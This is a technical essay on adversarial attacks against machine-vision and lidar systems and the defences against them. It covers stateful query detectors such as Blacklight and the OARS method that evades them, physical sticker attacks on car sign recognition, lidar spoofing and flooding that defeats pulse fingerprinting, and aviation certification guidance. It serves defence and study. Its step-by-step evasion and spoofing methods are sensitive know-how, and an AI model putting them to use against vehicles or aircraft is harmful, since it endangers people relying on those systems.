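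Suppose a service closes an account after five blocked pictures. A label-only attack works near the decision boundary, where perhaps half of its queries are blocked. An attack of 180 queries would then produce 90 blocked pictures and use up 18 accounts. If only five were blocked, the attacker would lose one account, even if the attack took several thousand queries. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks with fewer blocked queries, and these often needed more queries in total. Against a filter, a slow attack may therefore use up fewer accounts than one that looks efficient by the usual count of total queries.

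This measure assumes that some of the model's answers are suspicious in themselves. That isn't true of a service that labels holiday pictures, or of a model that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line, for which "three metres left" is an ordinary answer. The operator of such a model has to look for signs of an attack in the queries instead.

### Detecting an attack from past queries

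An attacker who is refining a picture submits many versions of it. According to Li and colleagues, consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average between 20 and 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for such clusters. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the general design:

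1. Compute a fingerprint of the new query, which is a short description that stays similar when the picture changes slightly.
2. Compare it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries.
3. Add it to the store.
4. Flag the query if it is too close to earlier ones.
5. Reject a flagged query or ban the account that sent it. Otherwise, run the model and return the answer.

Chen and colleagues proposed the first defence of this kind against adversarial examples. It keeps a separate history for each account. A small neural network E turns every picture into 256 numbers, and the developer trains it so that a rotated, shifted or brightened copy gets nearly the same numbers as the original. For a new picture x, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures x₁ to x₅₀ in the account's history and computes the average distance

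(1/50) · Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖₂.

It flags the query if this average is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would raise a false alarm. The service then clears the history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query was flagged.

Chen and colleagues counted flags because the attacker loses an account with each one. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with an l_∞ limit of 0.05, aiming to make it output a particular wrong class. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time, but needed 14,720 queries and 288 accounts on average. NES needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. The best attack they designed to evade the detector disguised each picture before submitting it. It succeeded on 76% of images and used 97 accounts. It used only 12 when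 the detector measured pixel distances instead of using the trained network.

The figures for both unmodified attacks work out to 51 queries per account. The detector can't flag anything until it has stored 50 pictures, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could. It therefore acted much like a limit of 50 queries on any one picture. This was a serious obstacle in 2019, when attacks took thousands of queries. Some attacks now finish within 50 queries, at least when the attacker will accept any wrong class, and these would never trigger the detector.

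Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who has one account and avoids being flagged by waiting until the service has deleted the earlier queries. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, the best attack would take 97 × 100 hours, or over a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending unrelated pictures. Doing so would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices. The service would pay at most 14 cents a month to store 100 hours of queries from a user who always sent as many as the rate limit allowed.

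The defence can't detect a transfer attack that makes no trial queries, or anything an attacker does with a copy of the model on their own computer. It also doesn't stop someone who will accept any misclassified picture. The classifier was 92% accurate, so that person could expect to find an error after submitting about 13 unrelated photographs.

### One database for all accounts

An attacker can also split one attack across many accounts. Li and colleagues tested this against Chen and colleagues' detector, which flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries because it cleared its history after every flag. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78–100% of cases.

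Their own defence, Blacklight, compares each query with those from every account. A neural fingerprint would make this slow, so Blacklight uses hashes:

1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale. Values of 137 and 140, for example, become the same number, so most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures.
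3. Convert each run into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the run changes. A secret ingredient, called a salt, keeps outsiders from calculating the hashes themselves.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 picture produces 3,053 hashes. If an attacker's changes alter D of them, the old and new fingerprints will share roughly 50 · (1 − D/3053) hashes. To avoid a flag, the attacker would have to alter about half the hashes without changing the picture so much that the model's answer became useless.

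In tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight detected every attack on four image classifiers. It usually needed two to seven queries to detect an attack, and up to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 tries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures raised a false alarm.

Li and colleagues considered three responses to a flagged query. A ban severely punishes an honest user who is flagged by mistake and barely affects someone with many accounts. Returning misleading answers takes more computation, and the developer must avoid accidentally sending the attacker a correct answer. They chose to reject only the flagged query, which inconveniences an honest user only a little and works no matter how many accounts the attacker has. But rejection stops an attack only if the detector flags nearly all of the attack's queries.

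The database of fingerprints would grow without limit, so Li and colleagues suggest emptying it about once a day. An attacker could then stop at each rejection and continue the next day. The fastest attack they tested needed an average of 1,092 days on CIFAR-10, or about three years, because the attacker got only about one useful answer a day. Half the successes of the newest label-only attack on ResNet-50 took 39 queries or fewer, which would take less than six weeks at one answer a day. Keeping the fingerprints for longer would slow the attacker down, but would also give honest users' pictures more chances to match a stored one.

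PIHA, published in 2023, also uses one database for all accounts and rejects flagged queries, but it uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to produce similar values for pictures that look alike. According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA blurs fine detail, separates brightness from colour and then records, block by block, how pixels compare with their neighbours.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

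Blacklight seemed to stop query-based attacks completely until Feng and colleagues designed an attack for such detectors. Their method, OARS, uses each rejection or ban to infer something about which queries the detector treats as similar. They added it to six existing attacks and tried them on four detectors: Blacklight, PIHA, the account-based detector of Chen and colleagues, and one for malware in industrial systems. The best combinations succeeded almost 100% of the time against each detector, whereas earlier attacks on the strongest one had succeeded close to 0% of the time. Feng and colleagues also tested several changes to the detectors, but the success rate stayed high.

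A developer can't easily remove this weakness from Blacklight, because it relies on refusing each suspicious query immediately, and the attacker can see the refusal. Chen and colleagues could hide the moment of detection by delaying the ban, although the attacker would then get a few more answers.

OARS still needs enough queries to gather information about the detector and then complete the attack. Liu and colleagues tested whether their 2026 label-only attack could succeed before Blacklight detected it. They allowed at most 100 queries against ViT-B-32, an ImageNet classifier, and counted an attack as a failure if Blacklight flagged even one query. Earlier attacks triggered a flag 95–100% of the time and almost never succeeded. Two versions of the new attack, adapted to Blacklight, triggered no flags and succeeded on 41% and 43% of images.

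The versions without any adaptation may be more worrying. Blacklight detected about 77% of these attacks, yet they still succeeded on 22% and 24.5% of images, often in fewer than 20 queries. The queries were not disguised, but some attacks finished before two of their fingerprints matched closely enough to be detected. The test covered one model and one detector, but it shows that using fewer queries makes an attack harder to detect as well as faster, because each query gives the defender a chance to notice it.

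### Adding the order of the answers

A detector based only on similarity can't distinguish an attack from a surveillance camera that sends repeated pictures of the same car park. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test, which checks for a trend in the model's confidence in the original class. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this confidence tends to drift as the attack proceeds. Lee, Fang and Chang expect it to vary without a trend across the car park pictures. The defender can use this test even if the service returns only labels, because the model computes the confidence values anyway.

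Their detector first collects groups of similar queries, using fingerprints that include random rounding to make them harder to predict. Once a group has at least 15 members, it takes the model's confidence in the class predicted for the first picture and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time. For n confidence values, this computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k),

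where rₖ is the correlation between values that are k places apart. Suppose there are 15 values and the test looks only at immediate neighbours. A correlation of 0.6 gives Q ≈ 6.6, which would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the values were unrelated. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q ≈ 1.6, which would arise about 20% of the time. Lee and colleagues flag a group when this probability is below 2.5%, so they would flag only the first.

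They mixed queries from five attacks with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from video cameras. The table gives averages over the five attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned on these data | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
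| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

They summarise this as a true-positive rate of up to 1.00 with a false-positive rate of at most 0.06. But the 0.06 is an average, and the false-positive rate was 0.09 in the ImageNet test with the Boundary Attack.

The evidence that the detector withstands an adaptive attacker is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OARS against the similarity stage alone, using two attacks and 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their version of OARS also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, and succeeded on only 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of almost 100% against Blacklight, though for the best of six attacks. The new detector may therefore have been tested against a weaker attack than Blacklight was in 2023.

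Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to hide the drift in confidence. They argue that anyone who got past the similarity stage would have to alter the pictures too much for the attack to be useful. That is plausible for long attacks, but the timing test can't begin until there are 15 similar queries. On average, the detector took up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet, so a short attack might finish before it is detected.

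### What false alarms cost honest users

If a false-positive rate of 0.06 means that the detector flags 6% of benign queries, a service that receives a million benign queries a day will wrongly flag 60,000 of them. If it also receives 1,000 attack queries and catches them all, only one flag in 61 will be genuine. Nobody could investigate each flag by hand, and banning every flagged account would shut out far more customers than attackers.

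Lee and colleagues also define the rate differently in their paper, as the share of flagged queries that don't belong to an attack. Under that definition, only 6% of the flags would be false, and the number of wrongly flagged queries would depend on how many attacks there were. Their results fit the first definition better. Lee and colleagues attribute most of Blacklight's false positives to the camera stills, which made up 29% of the benign queries, and Blacklight's rate on CIFAR-10 was 31%.

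The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on what honest users send. Li and colleagues measured a rate under 0.1% for Blacklight on collections of distinct photographs. Lee and colleagues, using the recommended settings, measured a rate hundreds of times as high, largely because they included video. A service whose customers upload unrelated pictures might have few false alarms with either detector, while a company that analyses security footage could find Blacklight unusable.

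Blacklight would flag the second copy of even an ordinary photograph, since the two fingerprints are identical. A customer whose connection drops may submit the same picture twice, or two strangers may upload the same popular image on the same day. The service could safely return its earlier answer for an exact copy, because repeating it gives an attacker no new information. Doing the same for a cropped or brightened version would risk a wrong answer.

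If a service bans users for flagged pictures, even a small error rate adds up over many submissions. At the 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues chose, a user who submitted 1,000 unrelated pictures would have about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. The chance would probably be lower for a user with a short history, because there would be fewer earlier pictures to match. Chen and colleagues say that a practical service may need a lower rate.

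A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the detector then misses more attacks. In Lee and colleagues' test, tuning Blacklight this way removed its false positives but cut the share of attack queries it caught from 91% to 54% on ImageNet. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) argues that this trade-off is fundamental to stateful defences and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of fingerprints. A better fingerprint can improve the balance, but developers have mostly chosen fingerprints and thresholds by trial and error.

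Stored queries can also expose the people who sent them. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself, partly because keeping users' pictures longer than necessary creates a privacy risk.

### Devices and vehicles

On a device that the attacker owns, the developer no longer controls the software that counts and compares the queries. The attacker can try to reset the clock, erase the history or restore an earlier copy of the memory. A secure enclave could make this harder, but the attacker could also buy several devices and divide the queries between them, as they would between accounts. Unless the devices stay connected, each has only its own history.

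A camera-based system also needs so many inferences in normal operation that no limit on their number could stop an attacker and still let the aircraft use its camera. At ten images a second, the system makes 36,000 inferences an hour and would exhaust a limit of 100 a day in ten seconds. An attack of 10,000 queries uses about as many inferences as 17 minutes of normal operation. If the runway model were as easy to fool as the undefended ResNet-50, one hour's allowance on the runway would cover about 200 attacks of average length.

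Similarity is also a poor warning sign, because successive images from a vehicle's camera are nearly identical. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight, with its recommended settings, on 100 sequences of camera images for each of two configurations. It flagged all 100 sequences in one configuration and 96 in the other. Their own detector flagged none, but many of the images shared the same background, as in pictures from a fixed camera. The view from a moving aircraft changes steadily, so the model's estimates would drift even without an attacker, and the timing test might mistake a normal approach for an attack. Nobody appears to have tried it on such images.

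The usual responses are unsuitable too. A website that wrongly rejects a picture annoys a customer, but an aircraft whose vision system rejects its camera images loses a source of guidance. Even a one-second delay matters, since a landing airliner covers about 70 metres in that time. The system could instead warn the pilot or switch to another means of navigation, but frequent false alarms would make this hard to tolerate, and an attacker might trigger the alarm on purpose to force the switch.

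Running the model on the manufacturer's servers would restore control over the queries, but the aircraft would then depend on a fast, unbroken radio link. Selling only to vetted airlines avoids that dependence and keeps most people from obtaining a unit. However, anyone who steals a unit or buys one second-hand can run as many queries as the hardware can process.

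## Restricting access to the sensor and the physical scene

An attacker who has found a damaging image by querying one device still has to get it to the target model. In a car or an aircraft, the image has to pass through a sensor. The attacker can alter the objects in front of the sensor, or interfere with the sensor and the data it sends. Valentin proposes preventing interference by keeping attackers away from the sensor and the computer. But light and radio waves can reach a sensor from a distance, and nobody can fence off everything a camera records.

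### Making an attack survive distance, angle and light

A perturbation calculated for a single image can easily stop working outdoors, where the light changes. The attack on the three-input model changed the input to (0.35, 0.55, 0.05), which lowered the score to −0.025 and produced class B. If the sun comes out and every value rises by 20%, the input becomes (0.42, 0.66, 0.06). The score is then 0.01, and the model outputs class A again.

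Attackers get around this by optimising over many simulated views at once. Anish Athalye and other colleagues published this method in 2018 as "expectation over transformation". In its untargeted form, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that achieves

max_δ E_(t~T) [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ],

where t is a random change of view, such as a new distance, angle or brightness, and T is the range of views the attacker expects. The procedure is:

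1. Draw several random changes of view.
2. Apply each one to the altered image and run the model on the result.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ for each view, and average the gradients.
4. Move δ in the direction that increases the average loss, keeping it within the permitted limits, such as the outline of a sticker.
5. Repeat, then print the result.

Athalye and his colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most viewpoints.

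An attack that has to work under more conditions needs a larger change to the input. If the brightness in the three-input example can vary by 20% either way, the attacker needs a limit of 0.152 instead of 0.143 to succeed at every brightness in that range. In a photograph, fine detail disappears as the camera gets farther away, so patterns that survive tend to be coarse and easy to notice. The attack also takes more computation. A label-only attack that takes 180 queries might need 18,000 if the attacker had to check every step in 100 simulated views, although this would still take only half an hour at ten images a second.

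Valentin cites experiments in which such attacks still worked when the viewpoint, distance and resolution changed. He also cites researchers who doubt that the attacks matter for a moving vehicle, because its view changes constantly. Tests on real cars are the best way to settle the question.

### Field tests on traffic-sign recognition

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers designed altered speed-limit signs using random changes of view and tested them without access to the model's internals. The signs consistently fooled a commercial car's vision system in real driving conditions.

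Newer evidence is less encouraging for attackers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular US brands, each from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to keep the cars from recognising them. They had no access to the cars' models, so they designed the stickers on two public object detectors, using three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers tested each one three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunlight.

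The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between research models, averaged 51.6%. The FTE paper had reported fooling a commercial car, but its attack failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues think that one major reason may be the cars' memory. After three of the cars had detected a sign, they remembered it until they had driven past its location. This happened even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has m separate chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds with probability x each time, the chances of overall success are

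- x^m for hiding a real sign;
- 1 − (1 − x)^m for showing a fake one.

With x = ½ and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to estimate how well attacks that hide stop signs would work at 25 to 35 mph. They photographed printed attacks outdoors, measured the success rate on single images at each distance, and calculated the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach:

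| Attack | White-box: single images | White-box: whole approach | Transfer: single images | Transfer: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box and transfer results come from different models, so they are not directly comparable. An attack can fail because it is weak over one range of distances. White-box RP2 hid the sign in nearly every image taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of images taken from between 5 and 10 metres. An attacker who optimises the average over many views can easily produce a sticker that works well at some distances and poorly at others.

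Memory can't fully explain the field results. The stickers fooled only one car, which had this memory, and the only car without it resisted all of them. The formulas also treat each chance of detection as independent, but a sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next, which would make the sign easier to hide than the formulas suggest. The slow driving may also have helped the cars, because it gave them more chances to detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the cars' private models differ from the public detectors the researchers used to design the stickers.

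The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate doesn't show that production cars resist fake signs. The cars' memory should make fake-sign attacks easier. For SIB transfer attacks, the estimated success rate was 64.2% for showing a fake sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one.

### Tampering with the sensor or its data

An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't have to alter the scene. In 2019, Juncheng Li and colleagues made a classifier mistake one kind of object for another by placing a mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots over the camera lens. The dots stay in the same place in every image, so a defender could detect them by looking for marks that don't move when the camera does. However, a drop of dirty water on the lens would look much the same, so a detector might raise many false alarms.

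An attacker with access to the cable or the computer can change the pixel values directly. This avoids the problems of printing, distance and light, and makes the attack much like those in laboratory experiments. Valentin cites attacks that add one constant perturbation to a whole video stream, which would suit an attacker who has put a small device on the cable.

The manufacturer can protect images from tampering on their way to the computer with an authenticated data link, in which the camera and computer share a secret key. The camera numbers each image and uses the key to calculate a short code from the image and its number. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ or the number is out of date. Without the key, an attacker can't produce the right code after changing even one pixel or substituting another camera. Locks make it harder to reach the key,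 seals show whether someone has opened the housing, and a tamper switch can erase the key when the housing opens.

A valid code proves that a particular camera produced the image, but a camera will authenticate a picture taken through a sticker just as readily as any other. The measures therefore cover different attacks:

| Attack | Contact with the device? | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the camera | yes | locks, seals, authenticated link |
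| Alter data on the cable | yes | locks, seals, authenticated link |
| Put a sticker on the lens | yes, briefly | inspection, checks for patterns that never move |
| Aim light or radio waves at the sensor | no | filters, shielding, comparison with other sensors |
| Alter an object in the scene | no | control of the area, robust models, comparison with other sensors |

Bitton and colleagues define access to a sensor's data more broadly, so that anyone who can manipulate an object in a camera's view has it. Restricting access under this definition would also mean controlling the scene. An airport can partly control the scene on a fenced runway, but a carmaker can't control every road sign.

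### Light and radio aimed from outside

Lidar is a useful test case for attacks without contact because researchers have studied such attacks on many commercial lidar sensors. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time the echo takes to return. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record an object at 15 metres instead. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts the false signal because it uses the same physical channel as the real one.

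To place false points precisely, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire in each direction. *You Can't See Me* (2022) notes that this timing is constant on some lidars and often appears in the manufacturer's public datasheet. Newer models vary the timing at random or give their pulses a recognisable pattern (pulse fingerprinting). Both features, which manufacturers introduced to keep lidars from interfering with one another, also hinder attackers.

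In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured how much the new features in recent lidars help against spoofing. Earlier work had focused on one old lidar, the VLP-16. Sato's team improved the attack equipment and injected more than 6,000 false points into it, compared with about 200 in earlier studies. But of the nine lidars they tested, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could produce a chosen pattern, such as the shape of a car. The new features stopped attacks that depend on precise timing, but an attacker could still hide objects by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, which drown out the real echoes and don't require knowing the timing.

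Pulse fingerprinting greatly weakened this flooding attack until some of the same researchers adapted the attack. The Hesai XT32, for example, sends pulses in pairs that are 250 to 450 nanoseconds apart and checks for a matching pair in the echo. If the attacker fires a pulse every 42 nanoseconds, two of them will always be within 21 nanoseconds of the expected spacing. An ordinary attack laser overheats at that rate, so Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used the lidar's scan timing to fire only while it was scanning the area they wanted to hide (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). In laboratory tests on two fingerprinting lidars, this removed at least 96% of the points in that area, while the older attack had removed at most about 20%.

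The same study tested the attacks on a moving car. The researchers put a laser beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing ten metres away from it. An infrared camera and a motor kept the laser aimed at a lidar on an approaching car, which a person drove at up to 60 km/h. The researchers tested a Livox Horizon with the older flooding attack and a Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, with the adapted one. The table shows how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack and how often it missed them under attack at 60 km/h:

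| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: detected, no attack | Livox: missed, attack | AT128: detected, no attack | AT128: missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

The Livox result is strong evidence that the attack works at speed, because the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was almost within its 20-metre braking distance. The AT128 result is convincing only at longer range, because between 20 and 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack.

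Sato and colleagues tested whether an attack would make a car crash, using a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Normally the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. The researchers also made the vehicle stop for a wall that didn't exist. However, the vehicle used an older lidar and drove at no more than 5 km/h in the crash test, so nobody has shown the full sequence from attack to crash at high speed with a newer sensor.

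A manufacturer could make the fingerprints more complex by adding pulses, but Sato and colleagues point out that this would increase the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Spreading the same power over more pulses would shorten the lidar's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that chooses new random parameters for each shot. Its design assumes that the attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict these parameters, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

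A lidar that rejects every false pulse may still lose the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to reconstruct the scene from the complete signal the receiver records. A simpler option is to detect the jamming and respond safely. Sato and colleagues expect detection to be fairly easy because flooding produces a distinctive random pattern of points. They suggest that the car slow down when it detects jamming. A landing aircraft can't slow to a stop, but the crew could abandon the approach and climb away.

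Attackers can also target lidar with radio waves rather than light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates this interference, which can enter a lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts even when the device has passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. Those tests are meant to catch accidental interference, but an attacker can choose the frequency that does the most harm.

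Cameras are vulnerable too. In 2024, researchers reported that infrared laser reflections, invisible to people, could mislead traffic-sign recognition. Pilots in the United States already report thousands of incidents a year in which someone points a laser at their aircraft. Most of these incidents are presumably not attempts to fool a model, but they show how easily light from the ground reaches a cockpit.

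### What a second sensor adds

A vehicle with a camera and a lidar can compare their readings, so an attacker may have to fool both. Suppose an attack succeeds against each sensor half the time and the outcomes are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle 25% of the time and cause braking for a false one 75% of the time. If it brakes only when both detect one, the figures are reversed. A second sensor reduces both risks only if the system can identify which sensor is wrong.

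Independence between sensors is also hard to achieve. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape misled both camera and lidar, so the attacker didn't need to attack each sensor separately. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can place false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real vehicle. The camera detects a vehicle in that direction, which appears to confirm the false lidar distance. The survey *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) adds that either a laser or a carefully placed object can produce the same false lidar points, so a defence that blocks only lasers would not stop an attacker who uses an object.

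Using several sensors of the same kind gives less protection than combining different kinds. Sato and colleagues expect that an attacker could aim a separate laser at each lidar on a car. They also say that manufacturers avoid pointing two lidars at the same area because the lidars interfere with each other, so fooling one may be enough. They think combining different kinds of sensor generally helps but is far from sufficient as a defence.

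Research on robots that locate themselves is closer to the runway problem. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on how a lidar-equipped robot locates itself during long-distance travel. The robot finds its position by matching its latest lidar scan to earlier ones, and false points can shift the match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a stronger attack and a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with readings from the robot's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The defence suppressed sudden position errors, but its settings were hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

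Inertial sensors are a good check on a camera because they don't rely on external light. But their errors accumulate, so the system must tolerate a growing disagreement between the two. An attacker who shifts the position estimate slowly enough could stay within that tolerance. Satellite navigation doesn't drift this way, but the survey of robotic vehicles describes GPS spoofing as more mature than other spoofing attacks.

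### Attacks on vision-based landing

No field attack on a vision-based landing system appears to have been published, although *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the main challenges for runway detection. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues searched a flight simulator for conditions in which a camera-guided light aircraft would fail to meet its landing requirements. They were looking for system failures rather than testing an attack, but such a search can reveal weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

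Results from cars may not carry over to aircraft. A car may pass within a few metres of a sign, but an aircraft starts its approach from kilometres away, so a pattern on the ground would have to be very large to affect the early images. Airport staff also inspect runways and control who enters. But an attacker may know the approach path precisely, so they have fewer views to simulate. A smaller pattern could be enough to attack the runway model in Valentin's example, because its camera is on an aircraft already on the runway.

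A landing system can also look for contradictions within a single image. *LARD 2.0* describes the later landing system by Valentin and colleagues as using a form of RAIM, a method from satellite navigation. In RAIM, a receiver uses signals from more satellites than it needs and checks whether they are consistent. A vision system can similarly check whether several points on the runway imply the same aircraft position. This should expose an attack that displaces one corner of the runway. An attacker who could shift all the points consistently would pass the check, although that is presumably much harder with paint or stickers.

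### Practising on a purchased copy

An attacker who has developed an attack using a purchased or rented unit needs access only to the target's surroundings, and only long enough to use the attack once.

*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker records a real object with a lidar of the same model as the target's. The attacker later replays the recording with a laser, so that the object seems to appear in front of the victim.

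Practice also affects how to interpret the results of Wang and colleagues. On the one car that their stickers fooled, two of the six stop-sign stickers worked on all three drives and the other four never did. An attacker who picked a sticker without testing would have had a one in three chance of choosing one that worked, while an attacker who had first driven the same model past each sticker would have known which two to use. The 6.67% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can't practise. Three successes in three drives don't prove that a sticker always works, since one that works only 37% of the time would still succeed on all three about one time in 20. But the attacker could repeat the test until they were confident.

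An authenticated link between the camera and computer makes it harder for attackers to practice on their own unit, because they can't simply unplug the camera and feed images straight to the computer, choosing every pixel value. They must instead show pictures to the camera on a screen, which adds noise and makes tiny differences hard to control. They could still repeat each picture and average the results to reduce the noise, or open the unit and try to recover the key that authenticates the link. If every unit had the same key, recovering it once would defeat the link on all of them, so the manufacturer should give each unit its own key.

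The attack also has to work on a unit that may differ slightly from the practice copy. Its camera may sit at a different angle behind a dirtier windscreen, but the attacker can include such differences in the simulated views. A software update is more disruptive because it may replace the model. The manufacturer could also train a different model for each group of vehicles, but it would have to test and approve every version, and attacks can transfer between separately trained copies, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

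### Hardware access and certification

Valentin's claim that hardware access makes certification nearly impossible is partly right, because no test of the model can show how the system will behave after someone replaces the model. An aircraft's mechanical parts have the same problem, since a saboteur could cut a control cable. Regulators still certify aircraft, on the condition that the operator controls who can work on them and inspects them regularly.

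The claim also treats hardware access as all or nothing. Someone with ten seconds beside a parked aircraft might put a sticker on the lens, but probably couldn't open a locked housing and replace the software. A computer that runs only programs signed by the manufacturer would make even a long visit less useful to an attacker. A mechanic with the right keys and tools could do far more. A certificate could state which of these attackers the design is meant to withstand.

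Whether anyone would notice the tampering also matters. A smashed camera is dangerous but obvious, and the crew can rely on other instruments. With a faint pattern on the lens, the system might appear to work normally until it gave a wrong position on the runway. Seals and self-tests can't prevent all tampering, but they can reveal some of these hidden failures, provided that somebody checks them before each flight and grounds the aircraft if any have failed.

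An attacker who buys a copy of the system can take it apart completely, while the aircraft they want to attack can still have its original parts, software and seals. That aircraft can still be certified, but the certifier would have to assume that the attacker has already practised on an identical system.

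## Access restrictions in certification rules and in practice

For systems that may face attackers, Valentin advised certifiers in August 2022 to require hidden parameters, protected hardware and perhaps private training data, but not formal robustness proofs or empirical defences such as adversarial training. Regulators have since published more detailed guidance. They mostly treat access restrictions as one option among several, and the European aviation regulator expects more testing than Valentin does.

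### Guidance from the European aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. It is non-binding guidance for companies that want approval for a system that uses machine learning. It has three objectives for information security:

- IS-01: identify the security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning;
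- IS-02: document how to reduce those risks;
- IS-03: check that the measures work.

For IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants consider poisoning, evasion (its term for attacks with adversarial examples) and "oracle" attacks, in which someone submits carefully chosen inputs and observes the outputs. EASA warns that oracle attacks can threaten the developer's intellectual property and also help the attacker design more harmful attacks. An applicant with a runway camera would therefore have good reason to consider an attacker who buys a unit and practises on it, even if they can't read its parameters.

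EASA doesn't prescribe a particular access restriction. It refers applicants to a 2021 list of controls from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The list includes limiting the information available about a model and adding adversarial examples to its training data, so an applicant could follow Valentin's advice or choose a defence that he considers optional. Either way, EASA expects them to check the result through analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing.

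EASA also notes that no recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that protections for machine-learning systems may weaken faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It wants these systems to fail safely when someone attacks them in a new way. Hiding the parameters doesn't help with this because it has no effect once an attack has succeeded, so the developer needs another safeguard, such as a second means of navigation.

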